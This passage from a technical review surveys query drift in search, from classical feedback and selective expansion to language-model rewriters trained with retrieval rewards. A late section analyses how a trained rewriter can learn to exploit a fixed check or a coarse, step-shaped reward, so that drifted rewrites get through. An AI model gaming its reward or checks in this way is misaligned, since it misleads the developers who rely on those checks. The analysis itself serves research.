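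Even relevant documents sometimes lowered performance for every system at the workshop when the systems took expansion terms from them. *Expertise drift and query expansion in expert search* identifies one way this can happen in systems that search for people. Such a system keeps a profile of each candidate's expertise, assumes that the top few candidates have the right expertise, and expands the query from their profiles. Expansion helped less than expected because the profiles drifted across topics. For example, the profile of a statistician who also publishes on beekeeping could add "hive" to a query about sampling methods, even if the statistician is a right answer to that query. Expansion worked once the system allowed for the amount of drift in each profile.

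The workshop also had systems exchange feedback documents. Very often, a system did better with documents from another system's ranking than with its own, and the number of relevant documents among them did not fully explain this. This may be because feedback from a system's own ranking repeats that ranking's mistakes, while another system's ranking contains different ones. If so, taking feedback from its own ranking hurts a system beyond the harm from weak documents.

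### Average gains and the topics behind them

Despite these errors, feedback usually helps on average. Carpineto and Romano report that the overwhelming majority of recent studies found gains of around 10% or more on measures that combine recall and precision. These studies include the 1998 paper by Mitra, Singhal and Buckley that is the source of the usual definition of query drift. Earlier experiments on small collections were inconclusive because gains in recall often came with losses in precision.

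At the workshop, eight versions of the seven systems ran 150 TREC topics with and without feedback. Feedback raised mean average precision for all eight, by 11% to 22%. The University of Massachusetts system, for example, went from 0.196 to 0.235. Harman and Buckley add that within any one system, feedback works very well on some topics and hurts others.

An average gain of this size can occur even when many queries get worse. Suppose ten queries each start with an average precision of 0.20, and feedback adds 0.08 to each of six queries and subtracts 0.05 from each of the other four. The mean still rises by 14%, to 0.228.

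Harman and Buckley express the problem as a sum. They break down the score on topic t, for system s with settings r, as roughly

e_t + e_s + e_r + e_sr + e_tr + e_st,

where each e is an effect of the topic, the system, the settings or a pair of these. The average gain from feedback belongs to the effects that involve the settings but not the topic. Harm to particular topics belongs to e_tr, which records how much better or worse a topic does under those settings than the general pattern predicts. It cancels out when researchers average over topics.

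The workshop's experiments suggest that e_tr is large. When participants varied the number of added terms from 0 to 100, every system's average results improved up to 15 terms. Some systems kept improving beyond that, but on those systems the best number for a single topic tended to be near 0 or near 100. Ordinary expansion hurts the topics that do best with almost no added terms. Choosing the best number for each topic in hindsight improved results by as much as 30%, though part of that gain is luck. Taking terms from short passages instead of whole documents raised the average by 1% to 2% in two systems, but improved only about half of the topics.

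Billerbeck and Zobel (2004), in *Questioning Query Expansion*, reached a similar conclusion from detailed experiments on two test collections. Developers normally tune the settings once and use them for every query, but Billerbeck and Zobel showed that no single choice suits all queries. *Efficient query expansion* reports the same result and still concludes that expansion usually delivers good gains, which is consistent because those gains are averages.

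It is hard to predict which topics will suffer. The workshop's participants found no simple link between the best number of feedback documents and obvious features of a topic, such as query length or the number of relevant documents. They also spent 11 to 40 hours of work on each of 45 topics to find out why systems had failed. They chose these topics mainly because scores were low and varied a lot between systems. The systems returned different documents, but on any one topic they tended to miss the same aspect of the request in their top results. Feedback cannot easily restore an aspect that is absent from the top documents, and it gives more weight to the aspects that are present.

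TREC ran a Robust track from 2003 to 2005 to focus on topics like these, which systems handled badly. Feedback can raise the overall average while making the weakest results worse, and researchers have since developed formal measures of this risk. Albishre's figures suggest why hard queries are vulnerable. For the 12 hard queries, 89% of the relevant passages in BM25's top 100 ranked outside the top ten, compared with 78% for the 49 easy ones, so feedback on the hard queries had less to learn from.

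Carpineto and Romano noted in 2012 that major web search engines did not yet use automatic expansion regularly. The likely reasons they listed included the time it takes, the damage it does to some queries, and the confusion of users who receive documents without the words they typed.

### Harm as users experience it

A lower score on a test collection means that fewer labelled documents reached the top. In *Explaining When PRF Fails*, Liang, McDonald and Ounis (2026) instead asked people to judge the results. They compared ColBERT, a neural ranker that matches learned vectors for the words of a query and a document, with ColBERT-PRF, which also uses vectors from the top-ranked documents. For each of 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, they combined equal numbers of results from the two rankings in a grid. Users opened the documents and selected the passages they found relevant,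 without knowing which ranking each document came from.

Users preferred the expanded ranking for 9 queries (20.9%) and the original one for 11 (25.6%). They had no clear preference for the other 23 (53.5%), where between 45% and 55% of their selections came from the expanded ranking. An average over all 43 queries would not show the 11 that got worse, and users of a live system would have no sign that it had expanded their query.

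The difference between 11 harmed queries and 9 that benefited is too small to show that harm is more common than benefit. The neutral band is also so narrow that if users made 50 independent selections for a query with no real preference, chance alone would put the share outside it almost half the time. A second study offers some reassurance. With 54 new participants, the same number as in the first study, Liang and colleagues turned expansion off for the harmed queries and kept it on for those that had benefited. Compared with expanding everything, users made an average of 10.5 more selections per query by an adjusted count, with the neutral queries as a control (p = 0.032). Turning expansion off for the harmed queries raised engagement by 68.5%, and using it for those that benefited raised it by 37.0%.

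The participants had not written the queries, so they had to guess what the original users wanted. Their preferences are better evidence of drift than a change in a retrieval score, but participants would miss cases where a plausible reading of the query was not what its author meant.

### Language models that expand queries without training on a score

A language model can expand a query from its own knowledge, without relying on the first ranking. It can also use the top-ranked documents, as classical feedback does. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi and Lin, 2026) separates the source of the added text from how the system uses it, and points out that experiments often change both at once.

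*When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 expansion methods, using 12 datasets and 24 retrieval models. The methods expanded the query, the documents, or both. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the expansions without any training on retrieval scores. In the main experiments, the retrieval models reordered the top 100 documents that BM25 had found.

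The table shows how three ways of expanding the query changed NDCG@10 on the 43 queries of the 2019 Deep Learning track. The scores are multiplied by 100, and the score without expansion appears next to each model's name.

| What the language model added | DPR (38.4) | Fine-tuned Contriever (62.3) | MonoT5-3B (71.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary document that answers the query | +18.8 | +9.3 | −4.0 |
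| Step-by-step reasoning towards an answer | +12.6 | +2.7 | −6.7 |
| Terms from the top three documents | +6.6 | +1.6 | −2.2 |

In Weller and colleagues' experiments, the same imaginary documents raised the weakest model's score by half but lowered the strongest model's score, and this pattern held on most of their datasets. Extra vocabulary helps a weak retrieval model find documents that use different words from the query. A strong model can already match many of those documents, so it gains less from the useful words, while the irrelevant ones still interfere with its search. Model size does not explain the pattern, because expansion hurt all sizes about equally in a family of models whose small and large versions had similar scores.

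Weller and colleagues then examined 30 examples where expansion had lowered the score. In two of them, the document that moved up was relevant but had no label. In the other 28, the expansion had added irrelevant terms that diluted the query or wrong keywords that made irrelevant documents look relevant. For example, the expansion added "Home Equity Line of Credit" to a query about using bitcoins as collateral for a loan, and an irrelevant document moved above a relevant one. These 28 cases are drift by the definition used here, but they don't show how often expansion causes drift, because the sample contained only failures. Some of the loss may also come from the form of the expanded queries, which none of the retrieval models had learned to handle.

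Results varied greatly by task. On Quora, where the system has to find another question with the same meaning, step-by-step reasoning lowered all three models' scores by more than 31 points. The documents there average only 12.5 words, so a long chain of reasoning probably obscures the question. On ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument of about 200 words, an imaginary document raised MonoT5-3B's score by 15.8 points. Expansion typically shortened these queries, making them more like the ones the model had seen in training. But long queries did not always benefit. On a dataset of descriptions of things people only half remember, the same method lowered MonoT5-3B's score by 26.8 points.

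The conclusion was the same with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. These models date from 2023, and current models make fewer factual mistakes, so the size of the losses is probably out of date. *When More Reformulations Hurt* found that additional reformulations can lower recall, so expanding a query more times is not a simple remedy either.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous queries

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* examines where the added text goes wrong, using three retrieval models and three kinds of expansion: a list of keywords, a passage that answers the query, and a paraphrase of the question. The keywords and passages came from gpt-3.5-turbo or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with no further training. The paraphrases came from gpt-3.5-turbo or a Llama model trained to imitate gpt-3.5-turbo's rewrites.

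The researchers had a language model answer each query and counted the query as familiar if the answer was at least partly correct. They then compared how expansion affected familiar and unfamiliar queries. With web queries, BM25 and Llama, the answer passage raised NDCG@10 by 4.0 points for familiar queries and lowered it by 1.1 for unfamiliar ones. Keywords changed it by +1.6 and −1.6 points, respectively. The paraphrase raised it by 1.8 points for familiar queries and barely changed it for unfamiliar ones, probably because rewording a question takes less knowledge than answering it.

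The damage occurred mainly in questions that began with "what" or "who". Answers to these questions often contain a proper name, and retrieval models give names a lot of weight, so a wrong name leads the search to the wrong documents. For unfamiliar "how" questions, keywords and answer passages still helped.

The comparison is not entirely even, because unfamiliar web queries scored 27.2 before expansion and familiar ones scored 20.1, which left the unfamiliar group less room to improve. On the Natural Questions set, the answer passage improved BM25's score by 7.4 points for unfamiliar queries and 9.4 for familiar ones. So lack of knowledge makes expansion less useful, but expansion can still do more good than harm when the retrieval model depends on matching words.

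Ambiguity causes a different error, in which the added text can be true but describe the wrong meaning. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* tested this with AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that belong to several different people or things. Adding answer passages from Llama lowered the Recall@100 of one neural model, Contriever, by 25.5 points for questions with four or more meanings and by 17.0 points for those with two or three. The researchers also ranked each name's meanings by Wikipedia page views and scored each meaning separately. Expansion generally helped or did no harm for the most viewed meanings, but it was less effective for less viewed ones. Only the paraphrase with BM25 beat the unexpanded query at every level of popularity. A language model that knows more would not necessarily avoid this error, because the query does not show which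 meaning the user has in mind.

Classical expansion can narrow a query in a similar way. Carpineto and Romano note that it sometimes moves results towards the most popular meaning in the collection. They describe this as an improvement in precision, which is true for users who wanted that meaning.

Results on TREC web topics show how a score can reward this kind of narrowing. For topics with four or more subtopics, adding Llama's keywords to BM25 queries raised NDCG@10 from 44.1 to 55.4, while Recall@100 fell from 58.8 to 41.4. For topics with three or fewer, NDCG@10 rose by 5.1 points and recall fell by 4.6. The researchers removed unlabeled documents before scoring, which can inflate a new method's scores, so part of the NDCG gain may not be real. Still, a developer who used NDCG@10 as the reward would train a rewriter to make these expansions more often, and losing relevant documents from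 the top 100 would not lower the reward.

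## Trials of safeguards that keep the original query in play

An expanded query tends to drift when the added terms carry too much weight relative to the user's own words. Researchers have tried several ways to limit the added terms' influence. These safeguards can improve robustness, meaning that fewer queries do worse than they would without expansion, but they can also lower average performance. None of the trials described here involved a rewriter trained on a downstream score.

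### A larger weight on the original query

In the "apple storage" example, the document about cellars stayed above the one about phones only if λ, the original query's share in RM3, was above about 0.26. But a high λ can also push down relevant pages that don't contain the query's words. Suppose the feedback contains only the two fruit pages, and the collection also has a useful page on root cellars that uses neither "apple" nor "storage". Its word shares are 0.4 for "cellar", 0.3 for "cold" and 0.3 for "fruit". Only the added terms match this page, so it scores 0.165 × (1 − λ), while the phone document scores 0.15λ + 0.08 × (1 − λ). Once λ exceeds about 0.36, the phone document ranks above the root cellar page. The safe range for λ therefore depends on how good the feedback is, and the system doesn't have that information.

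Developers usually tune λ on old queries. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, chose a value between 0.1 and 0.9 for each of four collections. On new queries, RM3 raised average precision on all four, by 2% to 32%. On one of them, the queries from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track, it still lowered NDCG@100 from 0.478 to 0.464. *When More Reformulations Hurt* fixed λ at 0.3 and had a neural model reorder the results. RM3 raised Recall@100 by at most 0.045 on three years of Deep Learning queries and lowered it by 0.003 on the fourth. Neither paper reports results for a range of λ values, so they do not show how much a higher λ would improve robustness.

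Systems that expand queries with language models often use a cruder version of this safeguard, adding one or more copies of the original query to the generated text. With a 5-word query and a 100-word generated passage, one copy makes up about 5% of the combined text and five copies make up 20%. *When More Reformulations Hurt* objects that any drifted terms remain in the combined query.

### Merging two sets of results

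Zighelnic and Kurland (2008), in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, searched with the original query and the expanded query separately, then merged the two sets of results. Merging lowers the rank of a document that ranks highly only because of a stray expansion term, since it scores poorly for the original query. The merged results were significantly better than those of the original query and more robust than those of the expanded one.

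The downside of merging the original and expanded queries' results depends on the merging rule. Reciprocal rank fusion, a later and widely used rule, typically gives a document a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list that contains it and adds the scores. A document ranked first on the expanded query's list but absent from the original's gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A document ranked 61st on both lists gets 2/121, or 0.0165, and so ranks above it. The rule protects well against off-topic documents that only the expanded query retrieves, but it also demotes the relevant ones that expansion is partly meant to find.

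Merging protects less against drift when there are many rewrites. *When More Reformulations Hurt* compared reciprocal rank fusion with the usual ways of combining queries, for three methods that each produced five reformulations. Over four years of Deep Learning queries, fusion raised Recall@100 in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 0.02. When five reformulations and the original are weighted equally, the original gets a sixth of the weight, so several reformulations that drift the same way can outweigh it.

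### Skipping queries that expansion would harm

Hauff, Azzopardi and colleagues (2010) report in *Query Performance Prediction* that query expansion worsened results for 20% to 40% of queries in earlier studies. In *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft found that expansion hurt nearly as many queries as it helped. Selective expansion tries to predict which queries expansion would hurt and shows their unexpanded results instead.

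Cronen-Townsend and colleagues tested three predictors. The clarity score measures how much the language of the original results differs from the language of the whole collection. A high score suggests that the original search already worked, so expansion can do more harm. But "salvaging, shipwreck, treasure", which expansion helped, scored almost the same as "supercritical fluids", which it harmed. The overlap score is the share of the top 100 documents that the original and expanded rankings have in common. Low overlap was associated with harm from expansion on some collections, but the relationship was reversed on two.

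Their best predictor, model comparison, looks at vocabulary. It finds the ten or so terms that most distinguish the original results from the rest of the collection, and averages

log₂(share of the term in the original results / share in the expanded results).

A score of 1 means that the expanded results use the distinctive terms about half as often as the original results do. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues computed scores for random one-word queries and skipped expansion only when a query scored higher than 95% of them. On the TREC 8 collection the threshold was 1.52, so the system rejected an expansion when its results used the distinctive terms about a third as often as the original results did, or less.

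| Collection | Mean average precision, always expanding | Mean average precision, expanding selectively | Skipped queries that expansion harmed / barely changed / helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 6 | 0.2013 | 0.2197 | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| TREC 8 | 0.2715 | 0.2812 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| AP88–90 | 0.2875 | 0.2894 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| TREC 5 | 0.1609 | 0.1621 | 1 / 2 / 0 |
| Query Track | 0.2219 | 0.2217 | 11 / 32 / 13 |
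| TREC 1+2+3 | 0.2490 | 0.2451 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| TREC 7 | 0.2524 | 0.2394 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

Outside the Query Track, which had 1,804 wordings of 50 topics, the system skipped expansion for only 22 of 400 queries. Expansion would have harmed nine of these and helped three. On TREC 6, the method achieved about 40% of the gain possible with perfect choices about when to expand. On TREC 7, wrongly skipping expansion for two queries lowered the average by 5%. The expanded queries came from the relevance model alone, without the weight RM3 gives the original query, so the system probably had more drift to catch than one that already uses λ.

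The method correctly rejected the expansion of "Lyme disease", where relevant documents had to use the exact term. It missed the harm from expanding "Legionnaires' disease", because "legionnaire" also means a soldier or veteran. Documents about veterans that also mentioned disease used the distinctive words as often as the original results did, so the score did not reflect the harm.

Amati, Carpineto and Romano (2003), in *Fondazione Ugo Bordoni at TREC 2003*, used a measure from information theory, InfoQ, to predict how much a query's average precision would rise with expansion. Selective expansion did about as well as no expansion on the worst topics, and better than full expansion over all topics. Their later paper, *Query Difficulty, Robustness, and Selective Application of Query Expansion* (2004), reports the same pattern. Developers would want this result because it protects the weakest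 queries without giving up the average gain.

However, the average gains from selection tend to be small. In the earlier trials that Hauff and colleagues list, the best improvements in mean average precision over expanding every query were 0.001, 0.004, 0.011 and 0.016. The system that gained 0.016 could also expand queries from an outside collection, and it gained nothing on a second data set.

Hauff and colleagues used simulation to find out why. They generated rankings of queries by predicted performance, with controlled amounts of error, and had the system expand only the queries near the top. They measured the accuracy of each ranking with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the predicted order is exactly right. When expansion helped every easy query and harmed every hard one, τ had to be at least about 0.4 for selective expansion to beat expanding every query in half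 of the simulations. When expansion also harmed some easy queries, equal to 10% of all queries, τ had to be about 0.55, which was roughly the best that real predictors achieved at the time. When that share was 30%, even very accurate predictions of difficulty improved results in fewer than a quarter of the simulations.

These thresholds apply to systems that predict how hard a query is and assume that expansion harms the hard ones. Collins-Thompson and Bennett, in *Predicting Query Performance via Classification*, instead tried to predict the effect of expansion directly. They assigned documents to 219 topics, such as cooking or computer hardware, and measured how much the mix of topics changed between the original results and the expanded ones. This change correlated with expansion risk at 0.30 on one web collection and 0.26 on another. They defined risk as the size of the gain or loss,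 so comparing topics is better at detecting that expansion will have a large effect than at detecting whether that effect will be harmful.

### Constraints on the added terms

Selective expansion accepts or rejects the whole expanded query. Collins-Thompson (2008), in *Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization*, instead made the choice of terms an optimization problem, with constraints meant to prevent the usual causes of drift. A simplified version is to choose term weights x that maximize

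Σ xᵢ × relevanceᵢ − κ × risk(x),

subject to a minimum amount of support for each aspect of the query. The constant κ sets how much risk counts. Risk has one part for each term on its own and another for adding a term given those already chosen, because similar terms tend to be wrong together. If no set of weights satisfies the constraints, the system leaves the query unexpanded.

Suppose a user searches for "beekeeping tax", and the system can add two of three terms: "hive" (estimated relevance 0.9), "honey" (0.8) and "deduction" (0.5). Choosing by relevance alone adds "hive" and "honey", which shifts the search towards beekeeping in general. If each aspect of the query must gain a term, the system adds "hive" and "deduction" instead, and the total estimated relevance falls from 1.7 to 1.4. If the estimates are biased towards whatever the top documents happen to discuss, the real loss may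 be smaller, or the constraint may even increase relevance.

In the 2008 experiments, the method reduced the number and severity of expansion failures while keeping the gains of the underlying feedback algorithm. Collins-Thompson's *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* describes a later version that also allows for errors in the estimates. This version optimizes over an uncertainty set, a range of values the true quantities might take, so a term whose value is very uncertain becomes less attractive even if its estimated relevance is high.

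The constraints can cover only the aspects the system identifies. They would help with "beekeeping tax", where both aspects are in the query, but not with "crepe cake", where the user wanted to watch people eating but didn't say so.

### Screening the feedback documents

Another approach removes off-topic documents before the system takes terms from them. Otero and Parapar had a language model judge whether each top-ranked document was relevant to the query, then ran RM3 only on the documents it accepted. The model wrote no text for the query, so every added term came from a real document.

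The trial compared two filters: MonoT5, a model fine-tuned to judge relevance, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. It also tested Llama with the narrative that comes with many TREC topics, which tells assessors what should count as relevant. The table shows average precision on the test topics. The perfect filter uses the assessors' judgments.

| Method | AP88–89 | ROBUST04 | WT10G | 2020 Deep Learning |
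|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query only | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| RM3, no filter | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.337 |
| RM3, MonoT5 filter | 0.298 | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.394 |
| RM3, Llama filter | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.372 |
| RM3, Llama filter with narrative | 0.334 | 0.239 | 0.212 | no narratives |
| RM3, perfect filter | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 0.435 |

Filtering raised the average on every collection and turned the loss in NDCG@100 on the 2020 Deep Learning queries into a gain. Its main drawback is the time it takes to judge up to 100 documents per query. A system with a good judge may do better by applying it to the final ranking instead. On the 2020 queries, reordering the original results with MonoT5 gave an average precision of 0.426, higher than either filter in the table. However, MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO, the same collection used for those queries, and reordering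 did worse than filtering on the other three collections.

On the three collections that have narratives, Llama closed 9% to 18% of the gap between unfiltered RM3 and the perfect filter when it had only the short query, and 42% to 52% when it also had the narrative. Otero and Parapar also counted how many queries each method improved and damaged. They give no figures, but report that the narrative greatly reduced the number damaged. A narrative describes the information need much more fully than a typed query does, so part of the remaining drift may come from what the user left out, which a better judge would not fix. Live systems have no narrative, but a user's recent searches might partly replace it.

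### Learning which reformulations to use

*When More Reformulations Hurt* describes ReformIR, which learns during a single search how much weight to give to each reformulation. A language model first writes several. BM25 then searches with each of them and with the original query, and the system pools the results. ReformIR has a reranker, MonoT5, which judges relevance accurately but slowly, so it can afford to judge only 50 or 100 documents from the pool. It chooses them as follows:

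1. It describes each document by its BM25 score for every reformulation and for the original query. It adds an RM3 score for similarity to documents that have already done well.
2. It predicts the document's relevance as a weighted sum of these scores, starting from random weights.
3. It sends the most promising batch to the reranker, which judges each document against the user's original query.
4. It adjusts the weights to fit the reranker's scores more closely, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget.

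Suppose, for example, that one document has a BM25 score of 10 for reformulation A and 0 for reformulation B, and a second document has the reverse. If the reranker rates the first document 0.9 and the second 0.1, the best-fitting weights are 0.09 for A and 0.01 for B. A new document that scores 8 on A alone then has a predicted relevance of 0.72, against 0.08 for one that scores 8 on B alone, so the reranker will soon receive mostly documents that A retrieved.

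One query asked what ingredients are in Supartz, a joint injection, but one of its reformulations asked what the ingredients were for. ReformIR gave that reformulation much less weight than one asking for the ingredients. ReformIR's recall for the query was 0.36, compared with 0.26 for the method it was built on.

The main experiments used five reformulations per query. The table gives Recall@100 for GenQR, which prompts a language model to rephrase the query. All three columns include MonoT5 reranking.

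| Deep Learning queries | Original query only | GenQR | GenQR with ReformIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.561 |
| 2020 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.675 |
| 2021 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.403 |
| 2022 | 0.164 | 0.193 | 0.236 |

In 2021, GenQR without ReformIR did worse than the user's own query. ReformIR was tuned on the 2019 queries, so the other three years are a fairer test. ReformIR also improved every other method tested, though some of the stronger ones gained less.

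They then varied the number of reformulations from 3 to 50 on the 2019 queries. GenQR's Recall@100 declined as the number grew and dropped sharply at 50, where it was worse than using the original query alone. ReformIR's recall stayed high and stable. A lack of useful vocabulary can't easily explain GenQR's decline, because 50 reformulations contain more of it than five. The decline fits the view that additional rewrites introduce drift unless something checks them against the original query.

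Recall measures drift only indirectly, and ReformIR differs from GenQR in more than its weights. It also adds the RM3 score and can change which documents to judge as the reranker's scores come in. Some of the improvement might therefore remain even if none of the reformulations drifted. ReformIR did not reduce average performance, and it added little delay compared with a system that already used a reranker.

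### What changes when the rewriter is trained

These safeguards have rough counterparts for a rewriter trained on a downstream score.

| Safeguard | Counterpart in a trained rewriter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the original query | Fidelity term in the reward | Developers have trained image-prompt rewriters with one |
| Merging two sets of results | Searching with the original and the rewrite in parallel | CoRe, a rewriter in live search, does this |
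| Selective expansion | Preservation option | WeFair's rewriter has one |
| Constraints on added terms | Required coverage of every part of the query | Analogy |
| Screening feedback documents | Rewarding only results that a judge accepts for the original query | Analogy to this method |
| ReformIR | Training on a reranker's scores for the original query | Analogy; ReformIR trains no rewriter, and its developers leave updating the rewriters to future work |

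A counterpart may exist without anyone having measured its effect on drift, and the counterparts also work differently from the rewriter safeguards. RM3 includes the user's words in every query it sends, while a fidelity term affects only what the rewriter learns. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues' system compares two sets of results before it rejects an expansion. A rewriter with a preservation option has to decide whether to keep the original query before the search, and a reward that isn't anchored to that query can teach it to rewrite almost every query.

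Parallel search limits the harm that drift does to the user's results, but it can also weaken the training penalty for drift. Suppose the original query finds three of five relevant documents, and the reward is the combined recall of both searches. A rewrite that drifts off topic and finds no relevant documents still earns 0.6, whereas it would earn 0 if scored alone.

The analogy with classical feedback is weakest over time, because errors in training carry over to later queries, while errors in classical feedback do not. A rewriter can therefore learn to pass a fixed check. Suppose 10% of a model's rewrites drift, and the check accepts 95% of the faithful rewrites and 5% of the drifted ones. Only 0.6% of the accepted rewrites are drifted. Now suppose training never rewards a rejected rewrite, and the drifted rewrites that pass score 0.5 higher than the faithful ones. At the optimum under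 a KL penalty with weight β, the drifted share of accepted rewrites rises to about 1% at β = 1 and to 46% at β = 0.1, even though the check's accuracy on each kind of rewrite has not changed.

If a check counts distinctive words, training can favour rewrites that keep the words and change the subject, perhaps like the "Legionnaires' disease" error. A stronger judge also makes errors. *When More Reformulations Hurt* also had MonoT5 score every passage in the collection for each query. The 100 passages it rated highest had a recall of 0.599 for the 2019 queries and 0.670 for the 2020 queries. Recall was higher, at 0.639 and 0.730, when ReformIR used imaginary documents as its reformulations and MonoT5 judged only 100 passages. Searching millions of passages may turn up many that the judge overrates, much as training finds overrated rewrites. Alternatively, the assessors may have labelled more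 of the passages that word-matching systems tend to find.

Developers could avoid some of this pressure by leaving a check out of training and applying it only when the system is in use. Training then wouldn't directly reward the rewriter for exploiting the check's mistakes. This protection would weaken if developers later trained the rewriter on clicks from the live system, because only rewrites that passed the check could have received clicks.

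## Training experiments with retrieval scores as the reward

Researchers have trained rewriters on retrieval scores for about a decade. Most of these scores come from relevance labels for the original query, so a rewrite that drifts off topic should earn less reward. Researchers report large gains in retrieval. They also report that some rewriters put guessed answers into queries and some return the query unchanged, neither of which was planned.

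### From searching for rewrites to learning them

Fernando Diaz's *Pseudo-Query Reformulation* (2016) treated rewriting as a search through a network of queries, adding or deleting a term at each step, and used no reinforcement learning. A performance predictor, like those used in selective expansion, estimated the quality of each query's results, and the search moved towards queries with higher estimates. Diaz reported that this worked on several public datasets. But a predictor doesn't use relevance labels, so one that favours tightly focused results could prefer a query whose results focus on the wrong subject.

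Changing a query one term at a time is also slow, because the search engine has to run again at every step. *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Nogueira and Cho, 2017) trains a neural network to choose several terms at once. The system first searches with the user's query and collects candidate words from the query and the retrieved documents. The network gives each candidate a probability of inclusion, and the chosen words form the new query. The reward is Recall@40. The network can drop the user's own words, since they are only candidates, whereas RM3 always keeps some weight on them.

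The experiments covered three tasks: finding the paragraphs of a Wikipedia section from its title, finding the Wikipedia article that answers a clue from the quiz show Jeopardy!, and finding the papers that a given paper cites. Recall@40 rose from 43.6 to 47.9 on the first task, from 23.4 to 33.7 on the second and from 12.9 to 15.1 on the third. The relevance model reached 45.1, 30.5 and 12.3 on the same tasks.

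Nogueira and Cho also gave one query, "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", to models trained on each task.

| Training task | Terms the model chose |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sections | serves, american, national, Winsted, accreditation |
| Jeopardy! clues | Tunxis, Quinebaug, Winsted, NCCC |
| Citations | hospital, library, arts center, cancer center, summer programs |

The quiz model favoured proper nouns, which are more likely to be answers. Two of them, Tunxis and Quinebaug, are other community colleges in Connecticut. The citation model chose terms for different aspects of the college, because finding a paper's references requires varied documents. One of its terms, "cancer center", is probably drift for someone looking up the college. The model was trained on the titles of academic papers, so this doesn't show that it drifted on its own task. But the example suggests that an anchored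 reward prevents drift for users only if their needs resemble those the labels reflect.

### How DeepRetrieval's reward works

The best-known recent experiment is DeepRetrieval, whose anchored reward came up in the discussion of theory. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, using PPO. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, and its reward is

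r(q, q′) = r_retrieval(q, q′) + r_format(q′),

where the second term rewards the required output structure. For standard search collections, the retrieval term is simply NDCG. For literature search and question answering, it rises in steps.

| Retrieval reward | Literature search: recall in the top 3,000 | Question answering: rank of the first passage containing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.7 or more | 5 or better |
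| 4.0 | 0.5 or more | 20 or better |
| 3.0 | 0.4 or more | – |
| 2.0 | – | 50 or better |
| 1.0 | 0.3 or more | 100 or better |
| 0.5 | 0.1 or more | 1,000 or better |
| 0.1 | 0.05 or more | 3,000 or better |
| −3.5 | Anything lower | Anything lower |

Because the reward increases in steps, the rewriter can narrow a query somewhat without lowering its reward. In literature search, a rewrite that finds 70% of the relevant studies gets the same reward as one that finds them all, so the rewriter could lose every study about children, for example, without penalty if they make up less than 30% of the relevant studies. Irrelevant studies don't lower the reward either, as long as they don't push relevant ones out of the top 3,000.

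The KL penalty does little to prevent drift here because its weight, β, was only 0.001. At the exact optimum, a difference of 0.1 in reward would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring rewrite by e^100. Training stops far short of that optimum, but any lasting protection against drift would have to come from the labels.

### What training did to retrieval

DeepRetrieval's largest gains were in literature search on the live search engines of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of trials. Each query describes the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome that a systematic review covers, and the relevant documents are the studies the review cites. On 4,217 test queries for publications, recall was 10.36% with the original query, 6.59% with the model before training, and 65.07% after training. The best earlier system, which had learned from example queries,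 reached 24.68%. For clinical trials, recall rose from 18.01% with the original query to 63.18% with DeepRetrieval.

Part of this gain comes from learning the search engine's syntax. One test query asked about giving surgical patients desmopressin, a drug that reduces bleeding, so that they need fewer blood transfusions. Joining the query's four parts with "OR" retrieved none of the 27 relevant papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained on the reward, wrote a compact Boolean query that retrieved 20.

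DeepRetrieval's rewrite of that request required "DDAVP", another name for desmopressin, and at least one of the terms perioperative procedures, blood transfusion, desmopressin or anticoagulant. Read literally, the rewrite no longer requires surgery or transfusion, so a trial of desmopressin for bedwetting could match it. The rewrite also required "Randomized Controlled Trial", although the request asked for a comparison with standard care without specifying a randomized trial. Systematic reviews often include only randomized trials, so this restriction could raise recall of the studies they cite. It would probably suit someone writing a review, but a doctor looking for reports of rare side effects could miss them.

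The standard search collections allow a more direct comparison because the same model was tested before and after training. The table shows NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for BM25 and for neural retrievers that match vectors.

| Collection | BM25: original / untrained rewrite / trained rewrite | Neural: original / untrained rewrite / trained rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical questions) | 14.7 / 29.2 / 34.0 | 37.0 / 32.4 / 37.7 |
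| FEVER (claims to check) | 44.2 / 46.7 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 69.9 / 84.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing two documents) | 61.1 / 48.3 / 63.1 | 70.0 / 62.0 / 70.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.3 / 63.8 / 64.6 | 64.5 / 62.1 / 66.4 |
| MS MARCO (43 web queries) | 44.8 / 23.0 / 53.1 | 70.4 / 60.0 / 70.4 |

Jiang and colleagues tested eight collections. With neural retrievers, the untrained model's rewrites scored below the original queries on all eight, while the trained model's rewrites always matched or beat the originals. With BM25, the untrained rewrites lowered the score on five collections and the trained rewrites on none. This pattern fits the theory if untrained rewrites often drift and an anchored reward corrects them. But low scores could also come from awkward phrasing or formatting, and a trained model can avoid losses by leaving queries unchanged.

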